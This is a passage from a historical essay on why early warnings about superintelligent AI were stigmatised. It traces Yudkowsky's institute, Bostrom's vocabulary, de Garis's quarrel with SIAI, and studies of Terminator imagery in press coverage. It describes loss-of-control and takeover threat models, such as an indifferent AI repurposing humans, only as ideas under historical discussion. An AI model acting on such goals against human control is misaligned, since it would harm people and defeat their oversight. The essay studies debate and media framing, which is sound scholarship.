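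Some first-hand evidence suggests that established researchers felt the same pressure. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. Kurzweil's book, which he found "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling", had helped persuade him. He described stating this view as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" to which he hoped he belonged. He published it anyway, and the worry he described was about what colleagues might think, not about anything they had done to him.

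### Speakers with different credentials

If researchers rejected the argument because of who was making it, we would expect them to have been more receptive when people with better credentials made it. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had very different standing, but all three warned that a highly capable machine with the wrong goals could be disastrous.

Critics held Yudkowsky's background against him. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan noted that Yudkowsky had never attended college and wrote with "the arrogance of the autodidact", though Horgan thought this was part of his charm. A critic in The New Atlantis, who had studied AI and software verification at university, criticized the advocates of "friendly" AI and wrote that anyone who understood the basics would laugh at the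 idea of guaranteeing how highly complex software would behave. The critic objected to enthusiasts' lack of humility, not their ignorance of the technology.

The technical point is a good one, and close to Karnofsky's. But it counts against SIAI's proposed solution rather than its fear, because a superintelligent program is more worrying if nobody can guarantee what complicated software will do.

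At least one AI developer could tolerate Yudkowsky's manner. Tallinn told GiveWell (2011) that Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on human-level AI, had urged other developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best case for studying what a change of speaker could do. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release in 2014 and thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been promoting without much success, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn the book. Instead, public figures praised it, and friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues in AI. He did not find the researchers' criticisms compelling, and the book's reception greatly surprised him.

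Krueger, who was in one of the world's leading deep-learning groups at the time, remembers a worse reception. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He says they often dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy", as though that were enough to show it was worthless. The word could have meant that Bostrom's claims were untestable, or that he belonged to the wrong department. In the second case, researchers had moved the boundary for outsiders from the university, which excluded Yudkowsky, to the field of AI, which also excluded Bostrom.

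Karnofsky's and Krueger's accounts can be reconciled. Karnofsky had expected silence, so an argument seemed like progress to him, while Krueger was having the argument every day. Both describe researchers discussing ideas they had previously been able to ignore. Krueger thinks they did so only because the press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves in public. Bostrom's position at Oxford may have helped the book get that coverage, but it did not protect him from the accusation that he didn't know what he was talking about.

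Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described the same shift in whose views counted. In his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he recalled that in 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. After Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk expressed concern, people said instead that no real experts believed in it. Popular Science, for example, contrasted Gates and Musk with "genuine A.I. researchers". Alexander responded by listing senior AI researchers who had said that superintelligence might come soon or be very dangerous, including David McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI panel's group on long-term control.

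Alexander chose the names because they supported his case, so we can't use his list to judge how common the concern was. But it shows that by 2015 it was no longer fair to say that everyone who raised the alarm lacked credentials. A reader could still reasonably ask what the people who built AI systems thought, since Hawking knew no more about machine learning than any other physicist.

Russell had the credentials that Bostrom lacked. He was a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and some 1,200 universities used his textbook. He spoke out a year before Bostrom's book appeared, but Krueger recalls that he got less attention than Bostrom, and his standing did not impress the deep-learning researchers around Krueger. If the subject's main problem had been a lack of respected AI researchers, Russell should have made more of a difference than Bostrom, a philosopher. The wide coverage of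 Bostrom's book seems to have mattered more than Russell's expertise.

Russell had a more encouraging experience. Alexander quotes him as finding that senior people in AI who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Senior researchers may have confided in a distinguished colleague while younger ones dismissed him. Fear of seeming unserious could explain why the senior researchers kept their concern private. However, Russell was trying to recruit them, which gave him a reason to be optimistic about their views.

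In January 2013 Huw Price, a philosopher who held a chair at Cambridge, argued politely in the New York Times that people should study the dangers of a possible singularity, but he did not persuade everyone. Dechter (2013) replied in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a research laboratory's blog, that he was "not remotely worried", and cited the many months he had spent trying to create an AI algorithm. He was judging the danger by how hard he found his own work, so his dismissal has more to do with expecting advanced AI to be far off than with Price's standing.

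The greatest weakness of any comparison between these speakers is that they did not speak at the same time.

| Speaker | Standing | Period | AI at the time | Reported reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No college education; own institute | 2000 to 2012 | Most researchers thought neural networks didn't work well | Widely thought "wacky"; few expert endorsements |
| Russell | Berkeley professor and textbook author | From 2013 | A neural network had just won the leading image-recognition contest | Dismissed by many deep-learning researchers; private agreement from some senior ones |
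| Bostrom | Oxford philosopher | 2014 | Google had just bought the AI company DeepMind for about $500 million | Public praise; annoyance among AI researchers |

The case for worrying about powerful AI was easier to make in 2014 than in 2004, with or without a degree. Karnofsky gave the excitement about deep learning as one of his reasons for changing his mind. By his account, Bostrom also wrote more clearly than Yudkowsky, and did not tell readers that the planet's safety depended on him. We can't tell how much of Bostrom's better reception was due to his Oxford post, his writing or the timing.

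The reaction of Krueger's labmates in 2013 is a useful check, because they heard the idea from a member of their own group before Bostrom's book appeared. They thought he was crazy and seemed surprised that anyone held such views. He got the impression that they had hardly thought about the question, so they were probably not reacting to the reputation of SIAI or de Garis.

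## How Bostrom and SIAI tried to set themselves apart

Krueger's labmates had hardly thought about AI risk, so their reaction reveals little about whose reputation had caused the stigma. The advocates were better placed to notice because they knew which comparisons people made whenever they raised the subject. They could respond by changing their vocabulary, their publicity and even the name of their institute. The things they avoided are evidence of what they believed was hurting them, but weaker evidence of what really was, because people often misjudge why others dislike them.

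### Bostrom's vocabulary

Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" long before he had a bestseller. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", first published in 1998, he made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. His method was close to de Garis's. Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power, asked when hardware would match it, and considered how soon engineers could learn from neuroscience how to write the software.

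In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts, which encouraged readers to treat it as one hazard among several. But he did not keep his distance from futurists. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond their present limits. The paper itself came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and had carried an article by Moravec in its first volume.

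By 2014 Bostrom was more careful about which ideas he was associated with. On the first page of *Superintelligence*, he said the book was not about "exponential growth" or the "miscellaneous notions" that people gathered under the name of the singularity. On the next page he said that writers had used the word in many senses, and that it had "accreted an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Since most of this was irrelevant to his argument, he proposed to "gain clarity by dispensing with the 'singularity' word".

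He therefore complained that the word was vague and had bad associations, and the associations he named were with utopia. Millenarians expect a perfect age to begin soon, which describes Kurzweil much better than de Garis. Geraci made a similar connection when he found an apocalyptic theology in popular books on robotics and AI, and pointed to the money and publicity behind Kurzweil's Singularity University. Someone trying to distance himself from the prophets of doom would have had little reason to single out techno-utopianism.

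Bostrom also dropped some of the claims that had made earlier writers easy to attack. He wrote that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously did not need curve-fitting or extrapolation from past growth, and that he was not arguing that a breakthrough was near. He warned that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones. In the preface he asked readers not to confuse each new idea with "the most similar-sounding cliché available in their cultural larders". He didn't name the clichés, but they presumably included killer robots.

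Bostrom evidently thought alarm was acceptable in a serious book, and he did not play down the danger. In the last chapter he compared humans to "small children playing with a bomb" and predicted that "some little idiot" would set it off. He thought excitement was out of place and that consternation and fear were closer to the right attitude. The term he took from Good, "intelligence explosion", also sounds alarming, and the Oxford Martin School advertised the book by promising readers genies, tripwires and "mind crime".

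Bostrom also didn't distance himself from Yudkowsky, whose lack of credentials was supposedly a problem. He thanked Yudkowsky in the acknowledgements and listed nine of his works in the bibliography, along with a chapter they had written together. Goertzel (2015) thought Yudkowsky's ideas were easy to find beneath the surface of Bostrom's.

### Films and indifference

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a comparison with the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. Writers invent and select events to make good stories, so even a large collection of stories is not a representative sample of real events.

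If humans defeated the robots in 95 of 100 films, that would not mean our real chances were 95%, because few people would pay to see a film in which everybody dies in the first minute. The same reasoning applies to people who fear AI because of *The Terminator* and to people who dismiss the fear because of it. A film about an epidemic makes a real epidemic neither more nor less likely. Yudkowsky's argument removes a bad reason for having an opinion, but it doesn't provide a good reason to expect a catastrophe.

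He also tried to change how people imagined dangerous AI. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited, he wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

Some journalists and critics of Bostrom understood the point. *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 portrait of the institute in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve, described its members as both anxious and excited about the arrival of superior beings. It explained that a paperclip-making AI "may not despise you in particular" but would still have a use for your atoms. A critic writing for IEET, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom had helped to found, agreed that Bostrom's superintelligence did not fit the science-fiction stereotype of rebellious robots, but complained that he saw only threats where a transhumanist should see opportunities.

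Some people still heard the old story of a robot uprising. The Weird Things blog post *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) responded to an article by SIAI's Michael Anissimov about controlling an intelligence explosion. It reassured readers that super-smart computers would probably not raise an army to dispose of us. That reassurance addressed Hollywood's version of the threat, since SIAI's argument did not require an army.

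Emphasizing the machine's indifference was also a poor way to tell SIAI apart from de Garis, whose artilects might kill us inadvertently too. SIAI differed more clearly in that it hoped to choose the machine's goals and did not predict a war between humans. If Yudkowsky had been worried about confusion with de Garis in particular, we would expect him to have stressed those differences.

### The institute's own publicity

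When SIAI later tried to set itself apart, it was largely distancing itself from its own past. It had chosen the word "singularity" because its founder, Yudkowsky, was an enthusiast. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 and "The Plan to Singularity" in 2000, the year he and two others founded the institute. Its stated mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Yudkowsky came to accept only between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

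SIAI was also willing to use Hollywood for publicity. In the spring of 2004 it announced Tyler Emerson as its new executive director and made Anissimov its advocacy director. It then launched a website called 3 Laws Unsafe to coincide with the July release of *I, Robot*, a film loosely based on Asimov's stories. Asimov's robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. In the film, a central computer concludes that it can best protect humanity by taking power away from people. SIAI used the film's publicity to argue that Asimov's laws would not make a real AI safe.

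The campaign criticised a solution taken from fiction, which was consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote three years later. But it also invited the public to think about SIAI and a robot film together, and it does not seem to have taught people the difference between the two. The New Atlantis reported the view that belief in "friendly" AI was itself a holdover from Asimov's robot stories. In 2012 the technology blog 33rd Square defended SIAI's work but credited the institute with the idea it had campaigned against, arguing that it would be foolish to build superior machines without trying to give them something like the Three Laws.

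The Singularity Summits were a larger and longer compromise. SIAI launched them with Kurzweil in 2006 and held one every year until 2012. *The Singularity Wars*, written by a supporter of the institute, describes them as SIAI's main means of publicity. They attracted "geek heroes" whose presence on stage suggested that SIAI was serious, even if they disagreed with its views. The article also describes the summits as "always off-topic", because the speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them and only occasionally about the intelligence explosion.

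Some speakers came closer to SIAI's subject but pictured the danger differently. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the 2007 Summit, Hughes (2007) predicted that "sentient, self-willed" machine minds would very likely arrive within fifty years and considered how to stop them from threatening everyone else. SIAI's point about indifference was that a machine could be dangerous without being sentient or self-willed.

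The press went to the Summits for the spectacle. Forbes (2009) called Kurzweil the singularity's "main man" and reported his prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence in 2029. Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, sounded much like de Garis when he told the magazine that humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". A presentation on self-driving cars was a favourite with the audience.

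John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit and, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful". His interview with Yudkowsky that year went badly, and he later admitted in Scientific American that he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. That was a reasonable assumption given the Summits, and Kurzweil was officially a director of the institute from 2007 to 2010. Someone who had looked through the board's minutes thought Kurzweil had not known this for most of that time because of a miscommunication.

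SIAI's staff criticised the enthusiasts in public. Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) reported that Anissimov, by then SIAI's media director, had written a long rebuke to transhumanists who expected technology to solve every problem merely by existing. Yudkowsky called Singularity University's work "technoyay". But for seven years the institute told people it was different from Kurzweil while inviting them to an annual conference it had started with him.

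### The change of name

The institute announced on 30 January 2013 that it had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it gave a commercial reason. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008, had bought the Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name "to avoid brand confusion". The announcement contained no criticism of the word "singularity" and said that staff and supporters naturally had positive associations with the old name.

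The institute also used market research to answer an expected complaint that the new name revealed little about its work. Researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They were talking about names in general, but "Singularity Institute" is a good example of a partisan name, because working there seems to imply belief in a disputed prediction. This is the closest the institute came in the announcement to admitting that the old name had social drawbacks.

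Supporters were blunter about the name change. *The Singularity Wars* congratulated the institute on having "managed to ditch two taboo words at once", "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". Its author had worked for a software company that would not use the second phrase even internally, although one of its founders had a master's degree in the subject. The company avoided the phrase because it had been taboo in the industry since an AI winter in the early 1990s. In online discussions of the change, one supporter called "singularity" pseudoscientific, and another said that people who heard the institute's old name immediately thought of Kurzweil.

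The MIRI timeline, compiled later, dates the change to 2012 and says it was meant to reflect a focus on AI research instead of broader futurism. The 2013 announcement partly supports this, since it mentioned "shifting priorities toward more technical research" as one of the new name's advantages, though not as the reason for the change. We can't know whether the institute would have given up the name without a buyer. But it sold the brand willingly, and an organisation that still thought the word was helping it would have been more reluctant.

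The institute's priorities did change. In the first newsletter under the new name, Muehlhauser reported that Anissimov had left in January because of the Summit's sale and "major changes" to the institute's communications strategy. The newsletter also described a week-long workshop in November 2012 where four people, including Yudkowsky, worked on the mathematics of systems that reason about themselves.

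A machine that rewrites its own program needs some way to judge whether it can trust its own reasoning, and self-reference makes this difficult. Consider the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 30%". If a machine assigns it a probability below 30% and has access to that probability, it can infer that the sentence is true and should assign it 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, it can infer that the sentence is false and should assign it zero. The group's solution was to give the machine only approximate access to its own probabilities, though to any degree of precision short of perfect. The machine can then settle on 30% without being able to tell whether its exact probability is below 30%.

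SIAI's mathematical work looked nothing like a Terminator film, but it is unclear whether the institute took up mathematics to look respectable. Karnofsky had criticised it severely in May 2012, and it had practical reasons to concentrate on research. One participant in the discussion of *The Singularity Wars* also recalled that writing about advanced technology had not attracted enough people "capable of thinking about the future in non-crazy ways". Yudkowsky had therefore spent several years building a community around clear thinking before the institute returned to AI. On this account, SIAI was worried about the supporters it attracted as well as the scientists it put off.

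### De Garis's quarrel with SIAI

De Garis, rather than SIAI, made the public break between them. He did so in an August 2012 essay in H+ Magazine, the magazine of the transhumanist association that Bostrom had co-founded. A 2013 copy of SIAI's Wikipedia entry, preserved on the blog Daily Quiddity, traces the nickname "singhilarity institute" to this essay. The fullest summary of the essay is 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012).

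De Garis thought that the plan to build a friendly superintelligence was "ridiculous, utterly human oriented, naïve and intellectually contemptible". He had five arguments:

- Humans are not clever enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times more intelligent.
- Advanced AIs will be neural networks too complex to understand, so people will have to run one to find out what it does, and by then it may be too late.
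- Terran politicians will ban artilects whatever SIAI tells them, so its work is pointless.
- Cosmic rays will damage the machines' molecule-sized circuits, and a mutated artilect may no longer be friendly.
- Engineers will evolve their AIs with genetic algorithms, whose results nobody can predict.

The second and fifth arguments are the best. They amount to the same objection, that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system that nobody designed in detail, and Karnofsky had already made a version of it. Cosmic rays are a much smaller problem. Ordinary computers already store extra bits to detect and repair the damage they cause, and a superintelligence trying to preserve its goals would have a strong reason to do the same.

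33rd Square thought the argument about politicians was by far the weakest, because bans on technology rarely hold everywhere. The argument also contradicts de Garis's own forecast of a war between Cosmists and Terrans, since the Terrans would have no reason to start one if a ban kept the Cosmists from building artilects. If a ban would not work, somebody will build an artilect, and it matters whether anyone knows how to make one safe.

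De Garis also accused SIAI of being too hopeful. In the essay's closing passage, which a blogger reposted as *Human Limits?*, he wrote that technology would "drown" humanity rather than augment it. He claimed that a cubic millimetre of sand had a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the computing capacity of the brain. This estimate is roughly right by his usual method, but it has the same faults as that method.

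According to the same Wikipedia entry, the economist James Miller defended SIAI, replying that even if it had no prospect of creating friendly AI, it more than justified its existence by spreading awareness of the danger. Within six months, the institute had sold its conference and was turning away from that kind of publicity.

Singularity Weblog reported that de Garis, by contrast, was technical consultant to a major Hollywood film about machines replacing humans as the dominant species, which he expected to come out in 2013, and to Steven Spielberg's planned *Robopocalypse*. He thought the films would make the subject mainstream by 2014. Spielberg postponed his film indefinitely. The subject did reach a large public in 2014, through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which does not mention de Garis.

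### Did the distancing work?

Bostrom had some success in separating the idea from Kurzweil. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile article, credits Kurzweil with popularising superintelligent machines but Bostrom with having "succeeded in legitimizing" the intelligence explosion. Yet its title still groups Bostrom with the prophets of the "singularity", a word he had dropped on the second page of his book.

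Neither Bostrom nor SIAI escaped comparison with science fiction films. Newspapers kept using Terminator pictures, and Bengio, as Krueger remembers it, still blamed science fiction for the concerns that followed Bostrom's book. A new vocabulary can't do much about this, because anyone who says that machines may kill everyone will remind people of films in which machines try to. It is also hard to credit the vocabulary with Bostrom's success, given how well he timed his book.

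### The silence about de Garis and Warwick

There is no sign that Bostrom or SIAI ever repudiated de Garis or Warwick by name. A note in *Superintelligence* on early figures who worried about AI mentions Wiener, Ed Fredkin, Good and Minsky. It leaves out de Garis and Warwick, but this means little, because its latest example dates from 1984, before either of them had issued a warning. More significantly, the book's bibliography, which fills about twenty pages, does not include *The Artilect War* or *March of the Machines*, two books by academics about exactly the possibility Bostrom was discussing. Warwick appears there only for *I, Cyborg*, his 2002 book about having devices implanted in his body.

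Embarrassment could explain why Bostrom omitted de Garis's and Warwick's warnings. He had moved in the same transhumanist circles as de Garis and evidently knew of Warwick, so ignorance is probably not the reason. A writer who wants scientists to take him seriously may also prefer not to deny a resemblance they haven't noticed. MIRI also took some care in choosing which predecessors to cite. In the 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser recommended a history of scientists who had worried about the consequences of their work, and his examples included Leó Szilárd and Joseph Rotblat, two physicists who had campaigned against nuclear weapons.

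Bostrom more likely left out de Garis because his work was irrelevant than because it was embarrassing, although some embarrassment may have made the omission easier. He cited other sensational writers, listing five works by Moravec, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and a 2001 newspaper article headlined "Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking". Moravec was useful to him for having argued as early as 1976 that engineers should be able to reproduce what evolution had achieved. De Garis made the same point 25 years later, and most of what was original in his book concerned a war between humans, which was irrelevant to Bostrom's argument.

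For SIAI, the comparisons its members reported hearing are better evidence than their silence about de Garis and Warwick. Strangers mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, Asimov and Kurzweil. The institute's staff and supporters complained about these comparisons for years, and they had every reason to notice if people were also bringing up de Garis. Warwick might have come up more often in Britain, but SIAI's audience was mostly American. SIAI's members seem to have said so little about the two professors because hardly anyone they spoke to mentioned them.

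## Studies of Terminator framing in the press

Strangers mentioned *The Terminator* to SIAI's staff far more often than they mentioned any professor, which fits the explanation that films and the press caused the stigma. Several research teams have studied press coverage of AI, and we can use their results to compare the dates of the coverage with the dates of the warnings.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

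*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) contains the longest record. Ethan Fast of Stanford and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had set up the AAAI panel, collected more than three million articles that the New York Times published between 1986 and 2016. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI's future, and marked which specific hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One listed concern was "loss of control". The examples given were the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the Terminator films.

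Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year. The true number is probably lower, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, but requiring two votes would have missed four in ten of the real cases. If the labels for loss of control were equally reliable, about 185 of the 231 were correct.

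| Period | AI in the New York Times | Science fiction and fear |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1994, before most of the publicity | Coverage falls after 1987 | The association between AI and science fiction peaks in the early 1990s |
| 1995 to 2009, the main period of the warnings | Coverage is lowest in 1995; typical keywords include chess, vacuum cleaners and search engines | "Doomsday" is not among the keywords listed |
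| Late 2009 to 2016 | Coverage rises steeply | Fear of losing control reaches more than triple its 1980s share of AI articles; "doomsday" is now a keyword |

These dates fit poorly with the idea that de Garis and Warwick filled the press with fears of a takeover. The association with science fiction was strongest before most of their publicity, and the large increase in fear that Fast and Horvitz report came afterwards. However, the data come from one American newspaper, and Warwick was mainly famous in Britain. There are also so few mentions that a single keen reporter could change the figure for a whole year.

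The dates also fit the press explanation poorly. If more coverage of dangerous machines led to more ridicule, the ridicule should have grown after 2009, but Krueger remembers it fading by about 2016. A defender of the explanation could reply that later articles often quoted people such as Hawking and Musk, so readers saw the fear attributed to someone famous. In that case, how journalists present the fear matters more than how often they mention it. Fast and Horvitz did not measure presentation. They analysed only text, so a photograph of a metal skull beside a sober article would not have affected their results.

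One article they quote shows how much presentation can matter. In 2009 the newspaper reported that a group of computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence", was debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. This was almost certainly the AAAI panel, so the article described the group as alarmed when most of its members were not.

### Older stories about machines

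Fast and Horvitz's figures don't show where journalists got their images. To investigate this, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, historians and journalists. The Royal Society's report on the workshops, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, describes popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West as either exaggeratedly optimistic or "melodramatically pessimistic". It summarises expert discussion and is not a systematic review, so we can't use it to estimate how common either kind is.

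One presentation at the workshops did use a large sample, a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, and identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* drew on a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to pair four hopes with four fears. For example, people hope machines will free them from work and fear machines will make them redundant. Only one of the four pairs includes the fear that machines will enslave or destroy us.

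The fear of killer robots is much older than *The Terminator*. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters. The play appeared nearly seventy years before de Garis's article in AI Magazine, so he and Warwick cannot have given the subject its association with killer robots.

The association is also not universal. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who represents the friendlier machines of Japanese fiction. If films were the main cause of the stigma, AI researchers in Japan should have found existential risk a less embarrassing subject than American researchers did. Comparing the two groups would test this better than counting articles in one country.

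### Newer studies

More recent research on the press is mixed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Sanguinetti and Palomo's finding that news outlets often present AI as frightening, opaque and beyond human control. But the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that, from June 2020 to September 2023, newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more nuanced and critical in their coverage than critics had assumed.

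Negative coverage of AI is often about problems other than killer robots. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compares 7,840 articles from liberal and conservative American outlets. The liberal outlets were more hostile to AI, apparently because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. A study that only sorts articles into positive and negative would count this worry together with fear of extinction.

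Academics also sometimes describe the danger in the language of films. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk, and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many of these linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous. One predicted that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". The argument about badly chosen goals requires none of this, so some academics, like journalists, were confusing it with *The Terminator*. However, Bareis and colleagues are critics of the field, and their 2024 search provides little evidence about the 1990s.

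### The launch of the Cambridge centre

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a critic of the singularity writers, announced a plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. All three had excellent reputations, so if careful language from respectable people could prevent Terminator coverage, it should have done so here.

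In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price said that advanced AI might be disastrous but that nobody could predict this with certainty. He compared our situation to that of gorillas, which are dying out because we control their environment, not because we are hostile to them. The centre would also study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator and described Skynet before quoting Price. It reported the scientists as saying that dismissing concerns about a robot uprising would be "dangerous", but put only that word in quotation marks. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* announced a center for "Terminator studies". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that, "believe it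 or not", the researchers would study a "Terminator style" takeover by robots.

| Outlet | How it presented the story | What the founders had said |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | A "robot uprising" that wipes out humanity | The machines would be "not malicious", but their interests would not include us |
| Fox News | "Terminator studies" | We might lose control to intelligences "simply indifferent to us" |
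| The Register | "RISE of the MACHINES", and death by robot more likely than by cancer | Tallinn felt "in his pessimistic moments" that an AI accident was likelier to kill him than cancer or heart disease |

In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on LessWrong, a reader checked 16 of the news stories. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the Terminator in the text. Only New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) had no such picture and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Guardian published a sober article by Rees, but referred to the Terminator in the header.

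The sample was small and informal, and Google News listed 119 sources for the story at the time. But the sample is good evidence that careful academics could attract Terminator coverage without predicting a war or billions of deaths.

The founders did make the story easier to sensationalise. A project manager at FHI who was in contact with them described the launch as a deliberate, "well-orchestrated" media campaign. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* adds that they announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. The university's announcement included Tallinn's remark about cancer and a warning of a "Pandora's box" moment, and The Register used both in one headline. Rees told WNYC Studios that computer networks might "develop a mind of their own", which is close to the plot of *The Terminator*. He also recognised that pictures from such films gave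 journalists "all the ingredients of a good story".

This coverage came too late to have started the stigma. Price, quoted in Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, was already complaining that people tended to regard the danger as a "flakey concern". He said in the university's announcement that it would be an additional danger if significant risks stayed outside "serious" investigation for "sociological reasons". Rees told WNYC that "flaky scare mongers" could take over the subject because hardly anyone was thinking about such risks. His worry fits the case against the sensational professors, though he did not name any scaremongers.

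### Films, journalists and professors

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg used the launch to explain how Terminator images keep returning. He says journalists look for a striking contrast, such as an ancient university studying wild future threats, and illustrate it with an image everybody recognises, even if the researchers have explained that the real danger is quite different. Other journalists copy the story and distort it further. The public, including journalists who later cover the subject, then gets its idea of AI risk from these stories.

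This cycle could run without de Garis or Warwick. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, five years before de Garis's article in AI Magazine and thirteen before Warwick's *March of the Machines*. The BBC and Fox reports on CSER both describe the films without mentioning de Garis or Warwick. Journalists who had written about Warwick for years may still have found it easier to treat Price the same way.

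A newspaper can illustrate a robot uprising with a film, but it needs a scientist's authority to report one as a serious possibility. Professors Warwick and de Garis were willing to provide that authority, which made them useful to journalists who already wanted a killer-robot story. The SSAISB's committee had seen Hollywood-style destruction and Warwick reinforce each other, and complained about both in the same article.

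Academics also influenced films. I. J. Good, who made the original argument, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and the stories about CSER also often mentioned HAL, the film's computer. Journalists were therefore comparing Price's warning to a film Good had worked on. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes science fiction and research as influencing each other, with eager media coverage adding sensationalism, but it does not measure which influence is stronger.

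### The missing evidence about researchers

None of these studies shows whether press coverage changed AI researchers' opinions. Fast and Horvitz came closest to measuring an audience's views. They trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise fear of losing control, applied it to Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found the same upward trend. But Reddit's users are not a sample of AI researchers, and the newspaper coverage and Reddit posts could both have been responses to the same events. *Scary Robots* reports a survey on how far people accept utopian and dystopian stories about AI, but it sampled the British public rather than AI researchers.

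At least two readers, neither of them an AI researcher, ridiculed the Cambridge centre in the terms the press had supplied. In a newspaper column, *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill called three of the dangers listed in the BBC's report "perfectly reasonable" and wondered whether the fourth was "mildly paranoid". In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes said he was pleased to find people willing to look sillier than he did, and accused them of taking "James Cameron's robot holocaust seriously".

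The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists working in industry complain privately that coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". It argues that research on the coverage better supports the opposite complaint, that journalists are too uncritical of AI. Researchers may remember the killer robot stories because those annoyed them most, and a few memorable stories could do more harm than many forgettable ones. But researchers can be angry with the press without thinking less of colleagues who worry about AI.

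Sandberg's "silliness heuristic" could connect the two. He argued that people judge from surface features whether an idea deserves thought, and that anything they associate with a silly idea also starts to look silly. Someone who has seen the Terminator skull may then dismiss the colleague's argument before hearing it. This is plausible, but Sandberg gave no data, and an association with Warwick could have had the same effect as one with the Terminator.

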